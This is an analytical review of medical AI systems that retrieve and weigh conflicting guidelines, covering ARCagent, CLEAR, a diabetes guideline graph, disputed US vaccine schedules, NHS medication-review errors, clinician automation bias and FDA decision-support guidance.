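Removing all text from IQWiG, the source on one side of the two treatment disputes, lowered the score by only 1.8 points. Removing the passages on genes and step counts, which have nothing to do with disagreements between guidelines, lowered it slightly more. Differences of about two points on this benchmark, including ARCagent's lead over Claude, are therefore probably noise. With no guideline text, the system still scored higher than Grok did with ordinary retrieval, so most of the marks evidently come from what Grok learned in training.

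The gain of 6.3 points over ordinary retrieval is the best evidence for the design, but it can't be credited to the registry alone. The full system also adds the topic boosts, and its settings include a threshold for "selective retrieval", so it may sometimes skip the search. Running the full system without the registry would isolate the effect of the registry.

### What Grok answered without the registry

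Chen uses the GET question to illustrate the system's benefit. The article says that Grok alone treated GET as an established approach and did not mention NICE's 2021 advice. But the answer the article quotes opens with "No" and reports that NICE's guideline advises against GET because of harms and a lack of evidence for benefit. It also cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the dangers of standard exercise advice.

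Grok left out IQWiG, so the article is right that its answer revealed no conflict. This is an example of what Kurfali called "conflict blindness". For a patient in England, though, Grok's answer was safe and close to the national guideline. ARCagent's answer added the missing source but misdescribed its conclusion. Which answer is more useful depends on whether the reader checks IQWiG's report.

### Questions that do not trigger the registry

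Chen penalises passages about the conflict when a question is on another topic, so that a person who asks about sleep doesn't get an unwanted account of the exercise dispute. But people who have never heard of the dispute are the least likely to use a phrase that prevents the penalty. Suppose a patient asks, "My physio wants me to walk five minutes longer every week. How do I keep that up?" This describes fixed increases in activity without using the words "graded exercise" or asking whether the plan is safe. If no phrase on the list matches, the program subtracts 2.0 from the scores of the labelled passages, including NICE's own passages on GET. The warning this patient most needs would then drop in the ranking, along with IQWiG's doubts about it.

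Other passages could still supply a warning, since the American sources in the collection also urge caution about exercise, and Grok may have been trained on NICE's advice. Chen reports no false alarms on unrelated questions but gives no rate for missed triggers, which are more dangerous. The program could catch some of these by checking both the question and the draft answer against the registry. If the draft encouraged the patient to keep adding five minutes, the program could retrieve the NICE passage before anyone read the answer.

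A registry can also omit disputes its maker did not think of. One of Chen's test questions describes a woman who has had symptoms for five months. The system's answer mentions the American minimum of six months and recommends reassessing her then. NICE recommends referring people to a specialist team after three months if they have all four main symptoms. This woman lacks one of them, cognitive problems, so she would not meet NICE's criteria either. But a similar patient with cognitive problems would already qualify for referral, and the same answer could delay it by a month.

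A list of disagreements also misses questions on which the sources are equally uncertain. Chen uses pacing as an example of an uncontested topic that should produce no conflict notice. A confident answer would still mislead, because NICE found the evidence on the best self-management strategy unclear and IQWiG noted "a striking lack of robust studies" on pacing.

### Building a registry for drug doses

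Chen's registry is a plain text file, so a clinician can correct an entry without retraining the model. But someone has to notice when a source changes its position, as IQWiG did between its draft and final reports, or the registry will keep presenting the old position as one side of a current dispute.

Chen suggests that the same design would work in other fields with new sources, conflicts and trigger phrases, but tested it only on ME/CFS. In its patient mode, ARCagent declines questions about specific drug doses. Doses might suit a registry better than exercise therapy does, because an entry can be short and exact. An entry for apixaban could list the American and European dosing rules side by side. A question that mentions the drug and the patient's kidney function could trigger it, so the doctor would not need to know beforehand that the regulators disagree.

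The main difficulty would be the number of entries. ARCagent has four, but the Israeli comparison of drug references found that just two references disagreed on whether 11 of 100 drugs needed any adjustment. Each entry would also need to specify the patient, indication and units, or the registry would list apparent conflicts as real ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) proposes automating part of this work by converting each recommendation into a condition and an action, which a program can compare across guidelines. Pharmacists could review the conflicts the program finds instead of searching by hand.

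## Weighing sources: CLEAR, a guideline graph and the US vaccine schedules

A conflict registry can show a doctor that two guideline bodies disagree, but not which one to follow. Source weighting is meant to settle which one, and some systems also weigh the retrieved documents against what the model learned in training.

### When memory and documents conflict

*Astute RAG* (2024), as cited in *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026), found that a model's memory and its retrieved documents led to different answers in 19.2% of cases. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the documents in 52.6%. These shares add up to 100%, so the count evidently covers only conflicts in which exactly one side was right. The study seems to have used general questions, so the rates may differ for guidelines and doses.

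With these figures, always trusting the documents would beat always trusting memory by only 1 percentage point over all questions (0.192 × 0.052). Judging every conflict correctly would add another 9 points (0.192 × 0.474), so nearly all the possible benefit comes from judging each conflict separately.

*Astute RAG*, as summarised in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), also proposes a way to weigh sources. The model writes down what it remembers as if it were a passage, groups it with the retrieved passages that agree with it, and drafts one answer per group. It then picks the most reliable answer, partly by how many sources confirm it. Counting sources can mislead when they all copied the same study, as the dosing guides for newborns probably did.

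### How CLEAR chooses an answer

CLEAR, which a team at Yale published in September 2026, keeps the sources apart for longer. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question three times: from memory, from a local collection and from a web search. The local collection contains 23.9 million PubMed documents, 18 medical textbooks and Wikipedia, and a keyword search supplies 16 passages from it. The web search supplies eight documents.
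2. The model grades each web document high, medium or low for quality, based on its authority, date and type.
3. In a step called the verifier, the model compares the three answers and their evidence, then chooses one of five routes.
4. If the web answer conflicts with the others, one of two checks decides whether it should replace them.

The five routes are:

- Consensus: at least two answers agree, and no serious contradiction remains.
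- Keep the answer from memory.
- Keep the answer from the local collection.
- Accept the answer from the web.
- Search again, because the evidence can't settle the question.

The "override guard" applies when the verifier is about to accept a web answer that conflicts with the others. If none of the web documents has a high grade, the system rejects the web answer. Otherwise, it runs a follow-up search on the exact point in dispute. The system accepts the web answer only if the new evidence supports it, fits the question and leaves no serious conflict unresolved.

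The "challenge audit" guards against the opposite mistake. It applies when memory and the local collection agree, the web disagrees, and the verifier has kept the older answer. One high-grade document or two medium-grade ones are enough to reopen the question, again with a follow-up search. For example, guidelines reversed their advice on beta-blockers after a heart attack. The audit could catch this change if memory and the local collection both contained the old advice and the web search found the new guideline.

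Agreement between the model's memory and the local collection is weaker evidence than CLEAR assumes. The same model writes both answers, and its training data probably included Wikipedia and much of PubMed, so an outdated claim could easily appear in both answers.

CLEAR also has no route for a real disagreement between authorities, because every route ends in one answer. For the 74-year-old who needs apixaban, it would have to choose between the American and European doses, and the step that writes the reply can't change that choice. That step could still mention the other dose among the evidence, but the design doesn't require it to.

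### What CLEAR gained

Wang and colleagues tested the system with the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B and OpenAI's o3-mini. The table gives scores out of 100 on five of their ten tests. NEJM-QA and MedQA contain medical exam questions, PubMedQA contains questions about research abstracts, MedRBench uses published patient cases, and HealthBench Hard uses health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

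| Test | Model | Memory only | Best ordinary retrieval | CLEAR, standard | CLEAR, extended search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM-QA | Qwen | 66.56 | 66.87 | 73.74 | 78.17 |
| NEJM-QA | o3-mini | 84.12 | 80.76 | 85.04 | 84.43 |
| MedQA | Qwen | 72.19 | 73.84 | 79.97 | 83.19 |
| MedQA | o3-mini | 92.38 | 92.14 | 92.69 | 92.85 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen | 78.40 | 80.00 | 79.20 | 79.40 |
| PubMedQA | o3-mini | 79.40 | 82.00 | 81.60 | 80.60 |
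| MedRBench | Qwen | 61.05 | 58.22 | 74.74 | 73.30 |
| MedRBench | o3-mini | 71.30 | 71.03 | 82.38 | 79.77 |
| HealthBench Hard | Qwen | 31.79 | 25.88 | 34.44 | 31.79 |
| HealthBench Hard | o3-mini | 33.34 | 30.51 | 24.22 | 33.34 |

The two headline gains, both with Qwen, are 11.30 points on NEJM-QA and 13.69 on MedRBench. The NEJM-QA gain comes from the extended version, which splits a question into several searches and repeats them. The standard version gained 6.87 points, so a good part of the improvement came from searching more rather than from weighing sources better.

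Some of Qwen's gain may also come from GPT-4o, a stronger model that ran the web searches. On the 126 internal medicine questions in NEJM-QA, standard CLEAR answered 95 correctly, 14 more than Qwen did from memory. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's search with Tavily, a separate search service, CLEAR answered 89 correctly, only 5 more than Qwen did from memory in that run.

The MedRBench gain is harder to interpret. In the Qwen runs, the web search found the case report behind the question for 62.5% of diagnosis cases and 77.6% of treatment cases. It never found the benchmark's own questions or answers, but a case report normally gives the diagnosis and treatment, and no such report exists for a doctor's new patient. Scores for the cases where the search missed the report would be a fairer measure, but Wang and colleagues don't give them.

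CLEAR helped o3-mini very little on the exam questions, most of which the model could already answer from memory. The gain on NEJM-QA was six questions out of 655. On MedRBench o3-mini gained 11 points, but there too the search had found most of the case reports. On HealthBench Hard its score fell by 9 points, and the researchers suggest that the extra evidence interfered with answers that were already good. The extended version avoided that fall, but its HealthBench scores are identical to the memory-only scores for both models. Perhaps it returned the answers from memory unchanged, or the published table contains a copying error.

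### What removing parts showed

The best evidence for CLEAR's checks comes from o3-mini's combined score on the three multiple-choice tests. The model scored 87.48 from memory, 86.99 with the local collection and 83.20 with the web search. CLEAR used all three and scored 88.34, so it must have rejected many wrong answers from the web. A simple majority vote among the three answers might have done the same, but the study didn't test one. It also didn't test CLEAR with only the guard or only the audit removed, so the contribution of each is unknown.

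Wang and colleagues tested Qwen without the follow-up search. The combined score fell from 78.13 to 77.22, a difference of 22 questions out of 2,428. The system had run 123 follow-up searches and changed its answer after only 12 of them, so those changes can't explain the whole difference. The other searches may have kept the system from accepting wrong answers from the web, or the scores may vary from run to run.

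Each question in these tests has a single correct answer, and the study does not separately score the questions on which the three sources disagreed. A separate score for those questions would show directly how well CLEAR resolves conflicts.

### Quality marks in a guideline graph

CLEAR grades its web sources after a question arrives. A system from Nanjing, published in August 2026, does the grading in advance. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, used language models to turn Chinese diabetes guidelines into a graph of 34,672 short statements called triples. Each triple links two things by a relation, such as "patients with hyperuricemia – use with caution – diuretics". (Hyperuricemia is too much uric acid in the blood, which can lead to gout.)

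Every triple carries a quality mark between 0 and 1:

quality = 0.3 × form + 0.7 × evidence

evidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × frequency + 0.5 × review

Form measures how well the triple fits the graph's vocabulary and rules. Agreement is the share of three language models that extracted the triple. Frequency rises with the logarithm of the number of guideline passages that contain the triple. Review is 1 if an expert accepted the triple and 0.5 if nobody checked it.

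A triple with perfect form that all three models extracted from a single passage has a frequency score of 0.36. If an expert accepted it, its evidence score is 0.87 and its quality is 0.91, which puts it in the top tier, "core" (0.85 and above). Without expert review, its quality is 0.73, which puts it in the middle tier, "extended". Triples below 0.70 are "exploratory".

For each question, the system ranks the relevant triples by 0.4 × quality + 0.6 × relevance and puts the top 15 in the prompt, along with five guideline passages. The prompt labels each triple with its tier and instructs the model to rely mainly on core triples and to treat exploratory ones as unconfirmed. For doses, contraindications and side effects, the model may use exploratory triples only for reference.

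The marks have two weaknesses. If a measure is the same for every triple in a batch, the system drops it and gives its weight to the others. In a test batch from the 2024 guideline, only agreement was left, so a triple that all three models extracted could score a perfect 1.00 without expert review, compared with 0.91 in the reviewed example. Experts then checked 1,888 triples from the batch and found 859 wrong, including 82 that all three models had extracted.

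The formula also has no term for date. Advice repeated in six passages gets a quality mark about 0.09 higher than otherwise identical advice in one passage. A superseded recommendation repeated in several older guidelines could therefore outrank its replacement.

### Fewer answers that contradict the guideline

On 301 questions, the system gave 8 answers that contradicted the guideline (2.7%), compared with 49 (16.3%) when the same model answered without any documents. Hu and colleagues call this percentage the conflict rate, but it doesn't measure disagreement between sources.

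Much of the fall in the conflict rate may therefore come from retrieval itself. The rate was already down to 4.7% when the quality marks were used only for ranking. Adding the tier labels to the prompt lowered it to 2.7%, a difference of six answers that could be due to chance. The evidence for ranking by quality is somewhat better, since ranking reduced the share of answers that missed a required fact from 8.3% to 5.0%.

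The share of claims without adequate support fell from 72.1% to 28.8% on the full set of 440 questions. The 28.8% remained even though the model had been given guideline text.

The results probably overstate how well the system works, because the researchers built the questions from facts already in the graph. One model, GLM-4-Plus, also helped extract the triples, wrote the answers and graded them. On a subset of 60 questions, conflicts fell from 25.0% to 3.3% when GLM-4-Plus wrote the answers, but only from 15.0% to 10.0% with Qwen-Max. In a more independent check, two diabetes clinicians rated 100 answers from each system on a five-point scale, without knowing which system wrote them. The average was 4.21 without retrieval and 4.68 with the full system.

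### Tracing a claim to its passage

Each triple includes the identifiers of its source passages, so a reader can check the source of a claim even if the answer doesn't cite it. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Which drugs should patients with hyperuricemia use with caution?"

1. The system recognises "patients with hyperuricemia" as an entry in the graph and collects the triples up to two links away.
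2. Two core triples come out on top. One describes niacin-type cholesterol drugs as unsuitable for these patients, and the other advises caution with diuretics.
3. The first triple points to passage 1178 and the second to passages 216 and 852.
4. A separate text search also finds passage 852, which explains that the advice is caution for hyperuricemia but avoidance for gout.
5. The model names both kinds of drug and cites passage 852. The other two passages remain available through the graph.

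The text search matters because a triple can lose the conditions of the original advice. Among the 859 wrong triples, 57 turned advice for particular patients or circumstances into a general rule. A triple such as "apixaban – dose – 2.5 mg" would be dangerous for the same reason. Readers can find the conditions by following the link to the passage, but they will only do so if the answer gives them a reason to look.

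### Where the US vaccine schedules stand

Both systems mostly look for the best-supported answer. The dispute over American childhood vaccines is a harder test, because official bodies disagree and the official position has changed several times in a year.

In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) compared American vaccine recommendations with those of 20 other developed countries. HHS concluded that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) should recommend fewer vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. The CDC cut its schedule that month, and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American children's doctors, challenged the change in court.

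On 16 March a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new schedule and restored the May 2025 version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. YubaNet reports that the judge objected because HHS had not consulted its expert advisory committee. The government appealed in April. In May, President Trump ordered agencies to align their policies with the HHS study anyway, according to Newsday. In August he issued his own list in the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). AJMC's *Trump Childhood Vaccine Order* (2026) describes this as reviving the blocked schedule without going through the advisory committee.

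An appeals court heard the case in early October. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one judge couldn't tell what authority the lower court's order rested on. The hearing is the latest known step in the appeal, so the order was probably still in force in early December. A ruling could change the federal schedule again.

There are therefore three lists, two of them from the federal government:

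| List | Date | Diseases covered by routine vaccination | Rotavirus vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC schedule that the court restored | May 2025 | 17 | Routine |
| White House order | 10 August 2026 | 11 | Decide with a doctor |
| AAP schedule | Web page of 17 August 2026 | 18 | Routine |

Vohnoutka's *Executive Order Calls For Fewer Routine Childhood Vaccines, Doctors Push Back* (2026) gives the count of 17 and reports that the order's legal force is unclear. The AAP's total comes from YubaNet. Patient Care's *New Childhood Vaccine Executive Order Draws Criticism From AAP, AMA, NFID* (2026) reports that the AAP and two other medical organizations have objected to the order.

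### Which rule picks which schedule

Suppose a parent in Ohio asks whether a healthy two-month-old should get the rotavirus vaccine, which protects against a severe stomach infection. A system could apply any of four simple rules:

| Rule | List it picks | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | AAP or White House | Which date the system stores |
| Government first | White House or CDC | Which federal document ranks higher |
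| Strongest evidence first | Probably AAP | Whether the system grades studies or descriptions |
| Patient's own country first | None | All three lists are American |

If a system ranks the newest source first, its choice depends on which date it stores. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) is a week newer than the White House order, so a system that stores page dates would pick the AAP. But the AAP's 2026 schedule already existed in March, so a system that stores the date of the recommendations would pick the White House. Either way, the CDC schedule would come last because it dates from May 2025, although a court put it back in force ten months later.

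A rule that puts government sources first doesn't settle which one to follow when the president's order conflicts with a CDC schedule restored by a court. Ranking the president above the CDC would favour the order, while ranking documents by legal force would probably favour the schedule. The developer would have to choose between these rankings, and few users would know about the choice.

**Strongest evidence first.** The White House list rests on the HHS comparison of national schedules, which shows what other countries recommend. That may be relevant to whether a vaccine should be routine, but it doesn't measure how well a vaccine works or how often it causes harm. The AAP says its schedule comes from a continuing review of data on each vaccine. A system that ranks research on a vaccine above a comparison of policies would therefore pick the AAP. To do this properly, it would have to examine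 the research behind both lists, because the White House also claims a scientific basis for its order. A model that grades sources by their wording could give the order extra credit for the phrase "Gold Standard" in its title. When Ahmed and colleagues put outdated advice under a heading that called it the "most current", GPT-5.5 usually followed it.

Putting the patient's own country first removes the foreign schedules but doesn't determine which American one to use. Adding the state would help with questions about school entry, since each state sets its own requirements, but it wouldn't settle the medical question.

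CLEAR wouldn't avoid the problem. If the model's training predates 2026, its memory would probably support routine vaccination, and the local collection might too. The web search could return the White House order, which the model might well grade highly for authority and date. The result would then depend on what the follow-up search found.

A better answer would tell the parent that the AAP and the restored CDC schedule both recommend the vaccine for all babies, while the White House wants parents to decide with a doctor. It should also mention the court case, because the CDC's position may change. The parent may also want to know about cost. An expert at the health policy organization KFF told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that insurers should apparently still cover the recommended vaccines for free if the order survives in court.

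### Which rules suit doses

Choosing sources by country works much better for doses than for the vaccine dispute, because a medicine usually has one label in force in each country. However, the local dose isn't necessarily the better one.

Ranking sources newest first is useful for comparing versions of the same document, such as the FDA's 2014 and 2025 apixaban labels. It can do harm when the documents are of different kinds, since a new conference abstract would outrank an older label that is still in force.

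Ranking government sources first is a reasonable default when a label covers the patient and the use. It doesn't help with unapproved uses or when the label lacks the relevant information. Ranking the strongest evidence first would be ideal, but many doses have little research behind them, as the comparisons of drug references found. For those doses, the rule could make a small difference between two weak studies look decisive.

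Neither CLEAR nor the guideline graph has separate results for doses. The graph's rule for exploratory triples applies to doses, but Hu and colleagues don't report whether it made dosing answers safer. Ahmed and colleagues tested ranking by date on reversals of medical advice in general, and it prevented some errors, but most remained.

Many systems combine the rules by adding weighted scores, so a close match in wording can outweigh the wrong country. Suppose a system scores each passage as 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × country, where country is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a doctor in Ohio, a European passage with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.67 and an American one with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.65, so the European passage ranks first.

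Applying the rules one at a time avoids this. For the 74-year-old with atrial fibrillation, now in Ohio, the system could sort five passages like this:

| Passage | Result |
|---|---|
| Current FDA label, 10 mg for a clot in the leg or lung | Removed: wrong indication |
| European label, 2.5 mg | Set aside: another country |
| FDA label from 2014 | Removed: old version |
| Abstract on patients who took less than the labelled dose | Kept as evidence, ranked below the label |
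| Current FDA label, 5 mg for atrial fibrillation | Basis of the answer |

Before answering, the system should compare the passage it selected with the one it set aside, so that it can also report the European dose.

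## Clinician review: medication reviews in NHS primary care

However a system ranks its sources, a doctor or pharmacist usually reads its answer before a patient gets the drug, and developers rely on that reader to catch mistakes. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had an experienced clinician check a language model's advice about real patients in north-west England, and their results give an idea of how many mistakes a reviewer has to catch.

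### One clinician and 277 patients

The researchers chose 300 patients from health records in Cheshire and Merseyside. An automatic rule had flagged 100 of them for a prescribing risk, such as methotrexate without folic acid. Another 100 had not been flagged but resembled the first group in age, sex and number of medicines. The last 100 came from the remaining unflagged patients. The researchers excluded 23 of the 300 because of poor data.

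The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It read each patient's coded history, listed any medication problems and proposed an action. The clinician then marked each problem and action as right, partly right or wrong, and added any problems the model had missed.

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Problem present, and the model found at least one | 206 of 206 |
| Problem present, and the model identified every problem correctly | 121 of 206 |
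| Problem present, and the proposed action was also right | 71 of 206 |
| No problem, and the model raised none | 59 of 71 |

The output was entirely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), but for only 34% of those who had a problem. Most of the sample came from groups with known risks or taking many medicines, so these rates don't describe patients in general.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the clinician saw the model's output before judging each patient. A problem that both of them overlooked would not count as a miss. Normand and colleagues estimated how far the output swayed the clinician by running the model ten times on the same records. In later runs it again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged at first, but it cleared only 62.9% of those it had first cleared. A new run should therefore agree with the clinician on whether there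 was a problem for about this share of patients:

(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) ÷ 277 = 87.8%

The run the clinician had seen agreed for 95.7%. The 8-point gap suggests that even an expert asked to find the model's mistakes leaned towards its answers.

### The classes of failure

The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five classes.

| Class | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
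| Acting confidently on too little information | 51 | Stop verapamil at once, without asking why the patient takes it |
| Applying a general rule to the wrong patient | 49 | Restart four heart drugs in a frail woman of 80 who had come off them |
| Misunderstanding how British health care works | 30 | Start insulin urgently in a woman who must already get it from a hospital |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, as an opioid |
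| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Stop amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Wrong facts made up only 14% of the failures. A clinician also rated how much harm each piece of bad advice would cause if someone followed it without checking. The ratings were no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. Only the verapamil advice could have caused severe harm, because the drug was probably controlling the patient's heart rate.

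The model did worse on more complicated patients. Its average score was 0.83 out of 1 for people on up to four medicines and 0.65 for people on 15 or more, whose reviews take clinicians the longest.

### Two ramipril tablets

One patient, a woman of 56, took two ramipril tablets, one of 2.5 mg and one of 1.25 mg. The model flagged them as a duplicate prescription that exposed her to too much of the drug, and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet. But her intended dose was 3.75 mg a day, which no single tablet contains. Following the advice would have cut her dose by a third.

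The model's instructions had warned about exactly this. They described duplicate prescriptions as a common way to reach a dose that no single prescription provides. The warning didn't prevent the error, perhaps because two entries for similar drugs can mean quite different things:

| Entries in the record | Model's response | What the entries meant |
|---|---|---|
| Ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg | Stop the smaller tablet | Take both, 3.75 mg in total |
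| Venlafaxine 225 mg once daily and 150 mg twice daily | Stop both, as a total of 525 mg | The 225 mg dose had replaced the other |
| Ramipril 1.25 mg and quinapril 5 mg | Treat as a dangerous duplication | Take ramipril only until quinapril is back in stock |

The ramipril entries only appear to conflict, like the doses of apixaban for different indications. To recognise this, a reviewer has to add the two doses, check which strengths exist and find out what the prescriber intended. A drug reference would help with the strengths but not with what the prescriber intended. A retrieved passage giving 2.5 mg as a usual dose could even seem to support the model's mistake.

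### What the study can show about conflicting sources

The system used no retrieval and had no access to the British National Formulary, NICE guidelines or PubMed, so the study can't show how a model handles two documents that disagree, or whether a reviewer would notice. It does show how a model applies rules learned in training to a patient's record.

Some of the errors may have come from conflicting sources in the training data. For 11 patients, the model applied thresholds that contradicted British guidelines. Those thresholds may have come from another country's guidelines or an older edition, or the model may have generated them without a source. The study can't show which.

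In another case, the model recommended a lower dose of apixaban for a 68-year-old man taking 5 mg twice a day, because his creatinine was 135 µmol/L. The clinician disagreed, since a raised creatinine justifies the lower dose only if the patient is also very old or very light. If the man weighs 80 kg, his creatinine clearance is about 52 mL/min, well above the European cutoff of 30, so the American and European rules both give 5 mg. A reviewer who knew only that regulators disagree about apixaban in kidney disease might have accepted the model's advice as the European position.

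The only conflict the study measures directly is between written rules and an expert. The clinician reviewed 73 patients flagged by automatic rules, which came from published, expert-validated safety indicators, and agreed in only 51 cases (69.9%) that the flagged risk needed action. A reviewer can therefore reasonably reject advice that follows its source perfectly.

Normand and colleagues conclude that better retrieval won't fix most of the failures, because they came from poor judgement about patients rather than missing knowledge. That is plausible for the frail woman's heart drugs, but they didn't test a version with retrieval. They do suggest looking up drug ingredients automatically, which should prevent errors like the one about Monomil XL.

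### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose a pharmacist in Ohio checks an answer that recommends 5 mg of apixaban twice daily for the 74-year-old man and cites the FDA label but not the European one. The pharmacist needs passages from both labels, because the FDA label alone can only confirm the dose and would not reveal any conflict with the European label.

Each passage needs a date or version, and preferably a note of whether it is still in force. It must also show which patients it applies to. For apixaban, that means the indication, the age and weight limits, and the measure of kidney function used to set each dose.

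Reading two 200-word passages takes about two minutes, and any calculation takes longer. The junior clinicians in the Singapore prostate study spent an average of 28 seconds per case, even with references.

The University of Wisconsin researchers who found the dangerous heart-drug dose in OpenEvidence were looking for errors. A doctor between appointments has a different aim, and experiments suggest that doctors often miss wrong answers.

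### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a retrieval system that searches skin disease guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

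Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
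| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is worrying because physicians who had the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% of cases in which they kept the right answer runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to think a passage supported the wrong answer and to switch to it.

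These questions each had one correct answer, so a passage could only seem to support a wrong answer. When sources really conflict, the cited passage does support the answer, so the omission could be even harder to catch. CORA's screen also hid the names of the guideline and the textbook, so the physicians could not have used a source's age or authority to decide.

In two randomised trials, researchers planted the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group got advice without errors, and the other got advice with errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning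 and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where the advice was wrong, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points.

The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which probably explains part of it. But correct advice may also have raised the first group's score, and without a group that had no AI, the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of those given faulty advice never looked at it.

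*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other language models' assessments. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

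This kind of light may work less well when sources conflict. If all three models were trained mostly on American documents, they could all rate the American apixaban dose as accurate, and the light would be green. A light that changed colour whenever two retrieved sources disagreed would be more useful to the pharmacist in Ohio.

Explaining an AI's recommendations to clinicians does not reliably protect them from its errors. *AI Consilium (2026)* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

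### Harm from what the advice leaves out

In all these experiments, the physician had a wrong statement to spot. A missing one is harder to notice, and missing advice accounts for most of the severe errors in Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*. NOHARM is a benchmark built from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9:

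- 7 to 9: the advice should include the action. Leaving it out is an error of omission.
- 4 to 6: the action is uncertain, and the model loses nothing either way.
- 1 to 3: the advice should not include the action. Recommending it is an error of commission.

An error counts as severe only if all three raters gave the action a 9 or all three gave it a 1. A language model graded the advice, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

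If a doctor followed a system's advice as a complete plan, it could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Four commercial tools that use retrieval had the lowest error rates, but retrieval may not be the reason, because their makers have also tuned them for medical advice in other ways.

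The share of omissions may be too high. The grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

NOHARM can't show how much harm source conflicts cause, because it gives no penalty for actions that specialists rated as uncertain, and most disputed treatments probably fall in that range. It also didn't assess citations. But an answer that leaves out the European dose has the same weakness as one that leaves out a blood test, since both look complete to the reader.

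The researchers also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote management plans for six cases each. They used conventional resources for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Many physicians ignored good suggestions. According to Wu and colleagues, adding everything GPT-5.4 had suggested would have made the physicians' plans score higher than both their original versions and the model's own plans. Doctors can therefore rely on AI too little as well as too much, and a warning that makes them more suspicious of every answer could also make them discard advice they need.

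### What the FDA asks of developers

American law depends heavily on the reader's ability to check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and drug labels.
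3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these can fall under the rules for medical devices, as can tools that advise patients directly.

The current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and which studies support it. They should also identify the software's sources, including the date or version of a guideline, tell the user when patient data are missing, and put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

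These recommendations would give the pharmacist in Ohio a dated source and some information about the patient group. They don't include citing a second source that disagrees. The FDA says that a recommendation's inputs should not "omit material information", and a cautious developer might count a conflicting guideline as material. But a tool that recommended 5 mg of apixaban and linked to the current American label could probably pass the test without mentioning the European guidance.

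Under the third condition, the FDA generally expects software to offer options, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Where experts dispute a dose, more than one may be appropriate, so a tool that hid the dispute and gave one dose might fall outside this exception.

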